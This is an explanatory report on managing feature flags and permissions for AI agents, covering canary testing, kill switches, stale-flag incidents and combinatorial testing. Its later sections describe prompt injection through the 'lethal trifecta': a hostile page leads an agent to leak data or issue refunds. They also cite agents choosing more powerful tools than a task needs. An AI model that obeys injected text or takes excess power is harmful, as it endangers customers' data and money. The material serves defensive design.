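The extra tests produced more false alarms. If a safe change has to pass n tests, and test i passes a safe change with probability pᵢ, then, assuming the tests are independent:

P(safe change passes all tests) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In the @Scale example, a safe change has an 86 percent chance of passing three tests. Adding three more tests lowers the chance to 23 percent, mostly because one of them is unreliable. Without that test, the chance is 76 percent. To find unreliable tests, Meta repeatedly runs each one on a setting that no service reads, so any failure must be a false alarm. AutoCanary then skips tests that fail too often. This cut the failure rate of individual canary runs by more than two-thirds. Meta knows of one large incident that a skipped test might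 have caught.

False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. The engineers on the podcast describe colleagues who assume a failed canary is noise and retry the change. Meta now compares the attempts and warns the engineer to stop when the same fault appears each time. This prevented a major outage when somebody kept retrying a change that caused crashes.

Canary tests can miss errors in some settings because a service reads them only when it starts. The canary applies the new value, but the service keeps using the old one until it restarts, so every measurement stays normal. Meta can force a restart for some services but is still looking for a general solution. An agent harness that reads its flags at the start of a session has the same weakness, so its canary should count only sessions that began after the change.

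AI is now multiplying the number of changes that Meta has to test. Its engineers are exploring whether to put every code change behind a setting, because they can reverse a setting much faster than code. In one recent case, a bad setting had reached four regions of Instagram before they reverted it, and reverting code there would have taken far longer. But if every code change were behind a setting, the configuration system would carry most of the risk of new code as well as its own.

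### Cloudflare's Snapstone

After its two outages in 2025, Cloudflare built Snapstone, a system that bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually. Snapstone monitors the network's health at each stage and rolls the change back if something goes wrong. Cloudflare says its teams could do this before, but it took each team a lot of work and they did it inconsistently. Teams can now use Snapstone for any risky kind of setting, including a data file like the one involved in the November outage or a control flag like the one involved in the December outage.

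Cloudflare says that this and related work would have avoided both outages. If the November file went out today, Snapstone would detect the failure while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because both faults produced errors within minutes, and monitoring detects errors easily. A fault that produced wrong answers instead of errors would be harder to detect. To catch the false bot scores in November, for example, a health check would have had to detect that websites were turning away too many people.

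Cloudflare now also uses AI reviewers to check all its code against written rules, one of which forbids the Rust shortcut that stopped the proxy in November. When Cloudflare changes the service that runs customers' programs, non-paying customers get the change first, so they bear more of the risk. The shop could start with employees' accounts instead.

Managing configuration as strictly as code takes considerable effort. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* calls gradual release of all configuration invisible labour, because nothing happens when it succeeds, and questions whether everyone needs it.

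Almost all the evidence that these systems work comes from the companies that built them. Guo and colleagues all worked at Meta except one, as did the engineers in the @Scale article and the podcast, and Cloudflare assessed its own repairs. These companies have data that outsiders lack, and they report some failures, but outsiders can't count the incidents that the safeguards missed. Meta says configuration caused a falling share of its large incidents after the AutoCanary campaign, but it adopted other protections at about the same time, so AutoCanary may explain only part of the decline. The university studies are more independent, but they test known errors in open-source software, not how well a company's safeguards perform over a year of live changes.

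### When the test takes longer than the emergency

A ten-minute canary is too slow for a kill switch, and MobileConfig's usual four and a half hours would be far worse. In four and a half hours, the agents at the company with 10,000 open sessions would make almost 11 million tool calls.

Flagsmith's *When Canary Alerts Go Wrong* describes this conflict during an outage at the company, which sells a feature-flag service. Its engineers rolled back a faulty release and tried to deploy a fix. Every release had to pass the full canary process, with no way to skip it in an emergency. The deployment tool blocked the fix because the alarms were still counting errors from the old version.

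A canary could reverse a kill switch. Suppose the shop's canary spec treats a sharp fall in completed refunds as a sign of trouble, which is sensible for most changes. When an operator turns refunds off during a fraud, completed refunds fall to zero on the test servers. The canary fails, and automatic rollback turns refunds back on while the fraud is still under way.

The usual answer is separate slow and fast paths. At Meta, ordinary changes to mobile apps go through both canary stages, and engineers use emergency push about once a quarter to correct a serious error. But ordinary changes are hard to keep off the fast path. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used a global switch for something that was not urgent. The podcast engineers also want to let colleagues release prototypes within seconds, for convenience rather than emergencies.

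The shop can let changes that remove power from the agent take the fast path and require changes that grant power to take the slow one, so that nobody has to judge how urgent a change is. A flag's value doesn't reliably show which kind of change it is. Turning off `require_refund_approval` grants power, and so does raising a spending limit or disabling a fraud check. Restoring last week's settings can also grant power if somebody has removed a capability since then, so a general rollback should not be able to use the fast path.

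Removing a capability quickly is safe only if the agent works without it. Operators seldom use a kill switch, so faults in it can go unnoticed for years. Xu and colleagues studied similar settings, which control error handling, backup and recovery, in six widely used programs. Depending on the program, between 14 and 93 percent of these settings had no dedicated check at startup. At one storage company, errors that stayed hidden until a setting came into use accounted for 75 percent of the most severe configuration problems.

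The shop can do the slow testing in advance because a refund flag has only two values. On a quiet morning each month, it could turn refunds off for 1 percent of accounts and confirm that the harness keeps running and cases reach the staff queue. If the operator then had to turn refunds off for everyone in an emergency, that setting would have recently passed a canary.

Staff need to practise emergency procedures as well as have the software for them. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage can lock its engineers out of the tools they need to fix it. Only a handful of people used to have emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since set up backup access to 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 staff. The shop needs at least two people who can turn off refunds without the main dashboard and have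 tried doing so.

### Granting refunds and removing them

The shop might use these rules for its refund flag:

| | Granting refunds | Removing refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A second person, beforehand | Any employee on duty, with a review afterwards |
| Automatic checks | Types, validators and tests with the real ceiling | Types and validators, which take almost no time |
| Live test | Staff accounts, then 1 and 10 percent of accounts, then all | None, if the last monthly rehearsal succeeded |
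| Delivery | The ordinary release system | Straight to the tool gateway |
| If measurements get worse | The system turns refunds off | The system alerts a person and leaves refunds off |

A change that lets the agent issue refunds should stay at the 10 percent stage for at least the six days calculated earlier. This delays refunds for most customers, but staff handle their cases until the agent can.

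Under the rules for removal, somebody will occasionally turn refunds off by mistake, which makes unpleasant but recoverable extra work for the staff. A crash like Cloudflare's in December would be worse. If the last rehearsal failed or is out of date, the operator could turn refunds off for 1 percent of sessions and wait 30 seconds before continuing. At the company with 10,000 sessions, the delay would let through about 20,000 more calls, but it would probably reveal a harness that crashes as soon as refunds are off.

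Turning refunds back on after the fraud ends counts as a grant. Even though the setting worked before, the shop should start again with a small share of accounts while it checks whether the repair works, because the people who committed the fraud now know which claims the agent will accept.

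## How do old flags become a hazard?

Flag debt is the burden and risk of flags that stay in the code after their purpose has ended. Suppose every customer of the shop has had the new checkout page since spring, but the program still checks the flag on each visit and still contains the code for the old page.

*Introducing Piranha* (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020) describes how this debt affected Uber. Programmers had to work around code that no longer ran, and they spent time maintaining and running tests for it. A fault in the flag service could also make the old code run again.

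Flags accumulate because they are easy to add and removing them can wait. According to InfoQ (2020), Uber's engineers managed more than 6,000 flags and fell behind on removing old ones because their records did not show clearly which flags were obsolete, ownership became unclear as people changed jobs, and developers had little incentive to clean up. A flag that is on for everyone may be left over from a launch, or it may be a kill switch that somebody is keeping on purpose.

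### How many flags outlive their purpose?

In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) traced every flag she could find in the histories of the open-source projects GitLab and Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines). Developers on both projects intend their flags to be temporary.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
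| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Still active in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active for longer than any flag yet removed | 8 | 25 |

These lifespans are far longer than the week or two Hodgson recommends for a release toggle. The median in both projects is about six release cycles, so developers may be scheduling clean-up around releases.

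GitLab has removed 88 percent of its flags and Kubernetes 74 percent, but GitLab's total grows faster because it adds so many more. The Kubernetes figure may be too high. Kubernetes developers reformatted or re-sorted their list of flags three times, and the totals seem to count each moved flag as both a removal and an addition. Excluding those roughly 211 moves, the figure would be about 60 percent.

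*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) counts over 56,000 flags in 623 code repositories at the delivery company DoorDash. Of these, 1,659, or about 3 percent, were stale in May 2026. DoorDash's definition is narrow. A flag is stale only if the code still refers to it, nobody has changed it for 90 days, and nobody has archived it, retired it or listed it as an exception. A flag that reached all users last month doesn't count yet. DoorDash estimates that removing a flag by hand takes one to two hours, so clearing the backlog would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours. Its staff create about 2,300 new flags a month.

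Companies seem to put more effort into creating flags than into removing them. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues looked for 17 practices in what 38 companies had published about their flags, and then surveyed practitioners. Clean-up practices were the least common. On average, each appeared in material from 3 percent of the companies, and 39 percent of survey respondents used it. The first figure is probably too low, because companies write about launches more often than clean-up. The second comes from only 20 people, who answered before AI tools could do much of the clean-up work.

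It is harder to show that flags make software worse. *How the Adoption of Feature Toggles Correlates with Branch Merges and Defects* (Prutchi, Campos Junior and Murta, 2021) identified 949 open-source projects that used flag software and, for those with enough history, compared the periods before and after adoption. The average amount of manual correction needed to merge different programmers' work fell from 13.3 lines per merge to 1.7, although the statistical effect was small. In the 79 projects suitable for studying defects, the average number of reported defects, adjusted for project size and activity, rose by about 456 percent.

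That increase was not statistically significant, because results varied greatly between projects and defects fell in 25 of them. Defects also rose by 48 percent in a comparison group without flag software. Prutchi and colleagues identified defects by searching for words such as "error" and "broken", a method that classified only 77 of 100 sample reports correctly. Even a clear result would have shown only a correlation, since a project may adopt flags as it becomes larger and more complicated. The study also compares projects before and after adoption, so it cannot separate the effect of old flags from that of flags in general.

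### Knight Capital's reused flag

The best-known failure from flag debt happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation.

Knight's order router, SMARS, took customers' orders and sent smaller ones to exchanges to fill them. It once had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm while it stayed off.

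In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that was about to start at the New York Stock Exchange. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused Power Peg's flag to turn the new code on. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

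The programme started on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each of them. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per customer order.

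Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so incoming orders with the flag activated it there too. Turning off the flag would probably have been safer, because both the old and the new code depended on it.

Knight lost over $460 million and paid another $12 million to settle charges brought by the SEC (2013). According to the SEC's order, Knight's parent combined with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013, although Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues write that the loss bankrupted the company.

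The old flag started the trading, but the loss grew so large because nothing automatically stopped the orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but exceeding it did not block new orders. The shop could avoid this by having its tool gateway enforce a ceiling on total refunds per hour, which would work whatever caused the excess.

### The flag that Google deleted

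Knight could have avoided all this by deleting Power Peg in 2003, but deleting old flags can also cause failures. Firebase is Google's toolkit for app developers, and many iPhone apps include its analytics package. The package fetches flags from Google, and some of these flags are kill switches for new features.

On 28 September 2026, Google's engineers deleted a flag they no longer needed. *Google Analytics for Firebase iOS SDK outage on September 28, 2026* (Mourits and Kahn, 2026) reports that the two-line change left behind a pointer to the deleted flag. The change passed Google's existing tests, but the package didn't check for a flag without a name, so apps crashed when they fetched the new settings.

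| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:38 | Engineers delete the flag |
| 17:41 | The faulty settings begin to go out worldwide, and apps start crashing |
| 17:59 | Crash alerts and outside reports reach Google's engineers |
| 19:16 | Engineers trace the crashes to the deletion and begin to reverse it |
| 19:52 | All servers have the old settings again |

The faulty settings were live for 2 hours and 11 minutes. They reached so many apps because Google releases kill switches globally and released the deletion the same way. The harm to each user was small, since the app normally crashed once and then returned to its previous settings. Google's public status pages stayed green because they mainly measured server health, and the crashes were on phones.

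Google promised to make the package ignore faulty flags and to block any deletion that leaves a broken reference. The first fix will reach users slowly, because developers have to put the new package in their apps and users have to install the update. Google is also working on releasing configuration in stages. Deleting an old flag is never urgent, so the shop should send deletions through its slow release path, even if it sends kill switches through a faster one.

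At both companies, a flag no longer matched the code that read it. The shop could retire a flag more safely in this order:

1. Remove the code that reads the flag, together with the behaviour that the shop no longer wants.
2. Confirm that every server and waiting job is using the new code.
3. Delete the flag from the flag platform.
4. Never use its name for anything else.

The second step would have revealed the server Knight missed. For Firebase, it would have meant waiting until hardly any phones had a version of the package that still checked for the flag.

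Deleting a flag too early can also do harm without causing a crash. If an employee deletes `require_refund_approval` because it has been on for everyone for a year, the harness will use the fallback value in the code. If that value is `false`, refunds will no longer need approval, and the shop might not notice until it checks its accounts.

### Getting flags removed on time

Many teams give each flag an expiry date when they create it. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues describe several ways to enforce the date. Slack alerts developers who have not deleted a flag by the date they chose. Other teams add the removal to their task list, but one practitioner has seen such tasks put off for six months, always at the top of the next list. A "time bomb" is stricter, because after the expiry date a test fails or the program refuses to start. A failed test is reasonable, but a program that refuses to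 start could cause an outage just because nobody deleted a flag on time.

Some teams limit the number of flags, so a developer has to remove one before adding another. Others write the code for removing a flag on the day they add it, while they still remember which parts of the program it affects. Each flag also needs an owner, preferably a team, since individuals leave. The design-software company InVision puts a task number in each flag's name to show which team has to remove it.

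Uber went further and automated the removal with a tool called Piranha. It takes the name of a stale flag, the behaviour to keep and the flag's author. It finds each place where the code checks the flag and replaces the check with a fixed value. It then deletes the code that can no longer run, along with its tests, and sends the change to the author for approval. Every week, Uber ran Piranha on flags that had not changed for a set period, such as eight weeks. A bot reminded authors who did not respond. Uber had removed about 2,000 flags this way by March 2020.

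Piranha matches fixed patterns in the code, which did not work at DoorDash because a flag's name, the function that looks it up and the code that acts on the result are usually in three different files. DoorDash therefore built a system of AI agents. The first agent looks up which value customers are getting on the flag platform, because the default in the code may be different. An engineer confirms the value to keep. Another agent then edits a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review.

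Chandratre and Datar evaluated the system's 50 most recent removals. Engineers accepted 31 unchanged and 14 after a minor revision. The other five needed significant help from an engineer because the agent had missed one or two links in a long chain of functions. The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees. At that price, DoorDash could process its whole backlog for about $8,000, plus the engineers' time for checking.

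Both authors work at DoorDash, and they studied code in only one programming language. They saw no bugs caused by the 50 removals, but the true bug rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. At that rate, clearing the backlog would introduce about 100 bugs. However, the agents used models from early 2026, and newer models may miss fewer links.

Automatic clean-up is riskier for an agent's kill switches. The shop's refund flag might stay on, untouched, for 90 days because there has been no fraud. Under DoorDash's definition, it would then be stale unless somebody had listed it as an exception. Removing it would leave refunds permanently enabled, with no switch for the operator to turn them off.

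### Permissions that nobody withdraws

Suppose a courier strike delays thousands of the shop's parcels. To handle the complaints, a manager turns on a flag that lets the agent refund up to 400 euros without approval. The strike ends after two weeks, but nobody is responsible for turning the flag off, and customers have no reason to complain about easy refunds. Three months later, a clean-up tool finds that the flag is on for everyone and proposes making the permission permanent. Keeping the current value is right for most features but wrong for a permission that was meant to be temporary.

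Users of coding agents can create the same problem by saving approvals so that the agent doesn't keep asking. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines eight coding agents and points out that a permission can be as narrow as possible when a user grants it and still become excessive later. The danger is greater with scheduled agents, which run when no user is present and depend on saved approvals.

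Researchers have paid little attention to withdrawing permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, finds that only 72 deal with what an agent is authorized to do. These works offer many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them or let them expire. The survey covers published research, so commercial products may be ahead. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in four other countries published guidance on agents that warns of "privilege creep", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption*.

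Excess permissions are also common outside AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. Most excess permissions persist because the people who hold them never use them, but an agent may be more likely to. In a test of 544 scenarios cited in the same paper, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases.

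The simplest remedy is to give every temporary permission an end date, after which the tool gateway refuses the call. If the strike flag expired this way, a few customers might have to wait for an employee to approve their refund. The expiry date on a leftover release flag, however, should only remind somebody to remove code, because if the new checkout's flag turned itself off, every customer would get the old page. A flag that imposes a safeguard, such as `require_refund_approval`, should not turn off automatically.

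*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accepts standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, but recommends checking all permissions continuously and revoking them automatically when an agent no longer meets the conditions. The shop could give its agent a standing permission to draft replies but require a manager to renew the higher refund limit every week.

### Old tools and new models

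A forgotten tool can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. Suppose the shop once built a tool that refunds a batch of orders from a spreadsheet. In tests, the model kept making spreadsheets that the payment system rejected, so the staff gave up on the tool but left its flag on. A year later, the shop moves to a newer model, which fills in the spreadsheet correctly. A hostile message that would once have produced an error could now trigger 500 refunds.

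Power Peg became dangerous in a similar way when programmers moved its counter and did not retest it. With an agent, the model changes, and the tool's code can stay the same. The old test results show only what the old model could do with the tool. This risk is an inference from how agents work, and the evidence for it is indirect. The test of 11 agents showed that many will use more power than a task needs, but it did not measure how often a new model succeeds with a tool that an older one could not use.

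The shop could record which model it tested each tool with. Whenever the shop changed models, the gateway would block any tool the agent had not used for 90 days until somebody tested it again. This would take less work than retesting everything, and blocking unused tools should cause little disruption.

Removing the tool's access to the payment system would be safer still. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out which permissions an agent needs each time it receives a task, and granting only those. Companies rarely do this for employees because it would take too much work, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can process. The paper argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. That is true, but a capable model may find another way to the same result. If the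 agent can still issue single refunds, it could pay out the 500 refunds one at a time, unless the gateway also limits the total.

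## Can every combination of flags be tested?

The shop's support agent has five capability flags. Each is on or off, so the agent can be in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states, and the shop could reasonably test them all. But every new flag doubles the number of states. With n flags there are 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for 10 flags and more than a billion for 30.

Some agents already have that many flags. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that the authors' team at the bank JP Morgan Chase rewrote in another programming language, adding 30 features behind flags. These features include fetching web pages, editing files, remembering earlier work and starting other agents. At one test per second, trying all 1,073,741,824 combinations would take 34 years.

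One of these flags, GUARDIAN, controls the agent's risk checker, which uses a language model to assess tool calls before the agent runs them. The checker is on by default but off in half of the possible states, and a successful test of web fetching with the checker on is weak evidence about web fetching without it. Whoever starts the agent can also change its flags at startup and put it in a state nobody has tested. Wang and Sengupta leave the added features out of the tests that compare their version with the original. Operators can turn all of these features off for a fair comparison, but that tests only one state in a billion.

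### Combinations in a gradual rollout

Because most platforms assign each flag separately, a gradual rollout tests few combinations. Two flags at 10 percent are both on for 1 percent of users, and five are all on for only one user in 100,000. If the shop has 10,000 accounts and rolls out each of its five capabilities to 10 percent of them, there is about a 90 percent chance that no account has all five. About 92 percent of accounts have one capability or none, so they can't be used to test how the capabilities work together.

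The full combination then arrives quickly as the shares rise:

| Share of accounts for each flag | Accounts with all five capabilities |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.1 on average |
| 50 percent | About 313 |
| 100 percent | 10,000 |

If the shop moved all five flags from 50 to 100 percent together, every customer would get a combination that only 3 percent of them had tried. It would be better to test that combination beforehand, away from customers, along with a good selection of the others.

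### Covering every pair

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of settings for any small group of flags appears at least once. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, define it for on-off settings as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each test and a column for each flag. In an array of strength t, any t columns contain every possible pattern of t values. For any two flags, an array of strength 2 therefore includes tests with both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on.

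Six tests are enough for the support agent:

| Test | Customer records | Web pages | Draft replies | Send email | Issue refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | On | Off | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | On | Off | Off |
| 5 | Off | On | On | On | Off |
| 6 | Off | Off | On | On | On |

In test 5, for example, the agent can send email but cannot issue refunds. It might tell a customer that her money is on its way when it cannot send it. The shop would miss this if it tested the agent only with all the flags on and all the flags off.

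The first test in the array has every flag off. Each flag is on in exactly three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each flag. Any two flags are on together at least once, because two sets of three cannot fit into five tests without overlapping. Since the sets differ, each flag is also on in some test where the other is off.

There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests can cover every pair among as many as ten flags. In general, N tests can cover all pairs of k flags if

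k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Several mathematicians independently proved around 1970 that no shorter list will do. The number of tests grows very slowly:

| Flags | Possible states | Tests to cover every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 |
| 30, as in the coding agent | About 1.1 billion | 8 |
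| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 10 |
| 403, as Tërnava counted in GitLab | About 2 × 10¹²¹ | 12 |

Covering larger groups of flags takes more tests. Covering every group of three takes 10 tests for five flags and 12 for ten. Covering every group of four takes 24 tests for ten flags, still far fewer than the 1,024 needed to test every combination. Free software such as SageMath, a mathematics program, can build the arrays (*Covering arrays*, 2022).

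### How many settings does a failure need?

Testing every small group of flags is enough only if failures depend on just a few flags at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger a failure. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, more than 70 percent of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that almost 90 percent of the web server's failures needed three or fewer conditions.

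NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, says in *Combinatorial testing*, last updated in June 2025, that nobody has since found a failure that needed more than six conditions. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls testing all groups of four to six conditions "effectively exhaustive", but adds that this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

These records contain only failures that somebody noticed and managed to explain. A failure that needed eight conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, so it might never have been recorded. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, avoided this problem by testing every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. Building the testing system took eight person-months, and running it took 4,376 hours of computing time. Of the 26,256 configurations, 35.7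 percent failed. Six faults accounted for 99 percent of the failures. Five of these faults appeared only when two options were combined, and the sixth needed four.

Knowing all six faults, Halin and colleagues could then measure how many a smaller set of tests would have found:

| Choice of configurations | Number tested | Faults found, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| The JHipster team's usual selection | 12 | 0 |
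| One with as many options on as possible, one with as few | 2 | 0.7 on average |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 |
| Every group of three | 126 | 6 |

The team had been running its 12 configurations after every code change, so it had presumably already fixed any faults they exposed. Random selection did almost as well as covering every pair. The tests covering every group of three options found the four-option fault partly by luck, because they also cover some groups of four.

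Feature flags may interact less than JHipster's options do. *On the Interaction of Feature Toggles*, an earlier study by Tërnava and colleagues, examined five open-source projects. It found that 7 percent of the flags interacted with one another, while 33 percent interacted with some other expression in the code. Interactions increased over time by 22 percent on average. They took simple forms, such as one if-statement inside another or two flags joined by "and". Developers can find interactions like these by searching the code and test those combinations first.

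### The lethal trifecta

Such a search might find nothing for the support agent, because the flags for customer records, web pages and email can be in separate if-statements, each of which offers the model one tool. But the tools interact in the conversation, where the result of one affects how the model uses the next.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes the best-known dangerous combination of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The support agent has all three when it can read customer records, open web pages and send email. A hostile page can exploit them because language models cannot reliably tell their operator's instructions from those in the material they read. If any one of the three capabilities is missing, the attack fails. Such attacks have worked against products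 from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Willison notes that the vendors fixed most of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the way data could be sent out, but they cannot do this for customers who combine tools themselves.

The trifecta is a three-way interaction, and the six tests above miss it because none has records, web pages and email all on together. Records and web pages are both on in tests 3 and 4, records and email in test 2, and web pages and email in test 5. An array that covers every group of three would include this state, but the test would still pass if the agent read an ordinary tracking page, so the tester also has to write a hostile page that works.

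Even then, one run is not enough, because a model can respond differently each time. If the attack succeeds once in 20 attempts, the shop would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed, and those runs would cover only one wording of the hostile text.

Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering arrays may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. An agent that makes ten calls, choosing among five tools each time, has nearly 10 million possible sequences. The program in their paper that most resembles an agent planned a NASA spacecraft's operations without human intervention. Testing all pairs found more than 80 percent of some kinds of planning bugs, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

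Covering arrays are therefore better suited to testing the harness than the model. They should be good at finding, for example, a crash that happens only when email is on and refunds are off. They offer much less assurance about what a model will do when somebody is trying to mislead it.

### Forbidding a combination

When operators already know that a combination is dangerous, they can forbid it without waiting for a test to fail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse hostile instructions, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session:

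| Property | Meaning | Support agent's flags |
|---|---|---|
| A | Processes untrustworthy input | Read web pages |
| B | Has access to sensitive systems or private data | Read customer records |
| C | Changes something or communicates externally | Send email, issue refunds |

If a task needs all three properties, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the operator needs some other reliable check. Property C is broader than the last part of Willison's trifecta because it includes actions such as refunds, which can do harm without leaking data. Drafting replies has no label here because an employee checks every draft.

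For the shop, an agent working without approval breaks the rule when this condition is true:

```
web_pages and customer_records and (send_email or issue_refunds)
```

The rule excludes a state if web pages and records are both on and at least one of email and refunds is on. Email and refunds can meet that condition in three ways, and drafting can be on or off, so the rule excludes 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 of the 32 states. But customers' messages are arguably untrustworthy as well, because anyone can write to a shop. If so, the agent has property A even when it cannot read web pages, and the number of excluded states doubles to 12.

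The flag platform can check this rule when an operator saves a change, without running the agent or predicting what the model will do, because the result depends only on the flags and their labels. The check works like the validator that rejects a refund ceiling of 10,000 euros. It is as fast with 30 flags as with five, because the platform examines only the state the operator is about to create.

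Percentage rollouts complicate this, since one change can put different accounts in different states. If records are on for everyone, and web pages and email are each on for an independently chosen 1 percent, about one account in 10,000 will have all three. The platform should treat a flag as on if it could be on for any account, unless the targeting rules keep the groups apart. The harness can repeat the check at the start of each session, using the account's actual flag values, and withhold email if the check fails.

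The rule also leaves fewer states to test. NIST's method for building covering arrays accepts constraints, so the shop can limit the tests to permitted states. Test 3 above would be excluded because it combines records, web pages and refunds. But with only 26 or 20 states left, the shop may prefer to test them all.

Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. The rule does not prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes or stop employees from approving actions without reading them. It also covers only a danger people already understand, so the shop still needs tests to find others.

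### Labelling the tools

The check is only as good as the labels. Each row in this table adds one more label to those above it:

| Label | States that break the rule, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Web pages are untrustworthy | 6 |
| Customers' messages are untrustworthy too | 12 |
| The web tool can send information out | 14 |
| The payment system is a sensitive system | 22 |

The last two labels are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can request a web page can leak data, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests. The payment label matters because the original condition allows an agent to read web pages and issue refunds as long as it cannot read customer records. A hostile page might still cause that agent to pay out money.

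One tool can have several of these properties. The shop's customer records include past complaints written by customers, so the records tool brings in untrustworthy text as well as private data. Willison gives the example of a GitHub tool that could read public reports from strangers, see private code and publish information. Switching on that one tool would create the entire trifecta without any interaction between flags.

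Labels can also become outdated. If a supplier updates the web tool so that it can submit forms, the tool's risks change but its flag stays the same. Meta suggests that tools could declare their own properties, which would save operators some work, but a careless or dishonest supplier could leave a property out. The shop should check the labels whenever a tool changes.

Under strict labels, customers' messages count as untrustworthy, so the agent cannot both read a customer's record and email her without approval, although doing so is a large part of its job. Narrower permissions can help. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that may write freely only to trusted recipients, which Meta treats as removing property C. The shop could let its agent read only the current customer's record and send email only to the address already on her account. A customer who sent a hostile message could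 then obtain little except her own data.

### Are flags independent?

One objection to all this checking is that most settings are unrelated to one another, and Meta's experience supports this. The company's largest app has more than 4,300 groups of settings, containing over 26,000 values. MobileConfig keeps the values within a group consistent but doesn't try to keep different groups consistent with each other. Guo and colleagues recall no outage caused by this in nine years of MobileConfig or 12 years of Configerator. Developers are supposed to put settings that depend on each other in the same group, and the groups have stayed small, with an average of 4.3 values.

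This is good evidence about ordinary app settings, where the colour of a button has no obvious way to affect the volume of the music. But a low rate of interaction among those settings is little evidence about capability flags, because an agent can pass the result of almost any tool to any other, even if no programmer has connected them. Twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Many of an agent's flags are still harmless in this respect. Of the coding agent's 30 flags, those for voice mode and cost tracking probably make little difference to an attacker. The operator can concentrate on the flags that give the agent one of the three properties and on those, like GUARDIAN, that can remove a safeguard. A sensible rule would forbid turning GUARDIAN off while the agent has all three properties. It is harder to judge whether the checker, when on, is reliable enough to replace human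 approval, and Meta is still researching this kind of automated oversight.

Meta's practice of grouping related settings would also help the shop. Suppose its agent can read customer records and web pages, and an operator turns web pages off and email on in a single change. The old and new states both satisfy the original rule. But if the flags are in separate groups, a server might receive the new email value before the new web page value. The agent would then have all three properties, a combination the platform never checked. If all the flags were in one group, the server would change them together.

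The timing of a change can cause trouble even when every server has the right values. Suppose the agent has already read a hostile page when the operator makes this change. The page's text is still in the conversation, so the agent can now look up a customer and email her details to the attacker. Meta allows an agent to change properties during a session, as long as the change interrupts the attack. For example, an agent can browse the internet first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The harness therefore has to track whether a session has ever contained untrustworthy text or private data, as well as which tools are on now.

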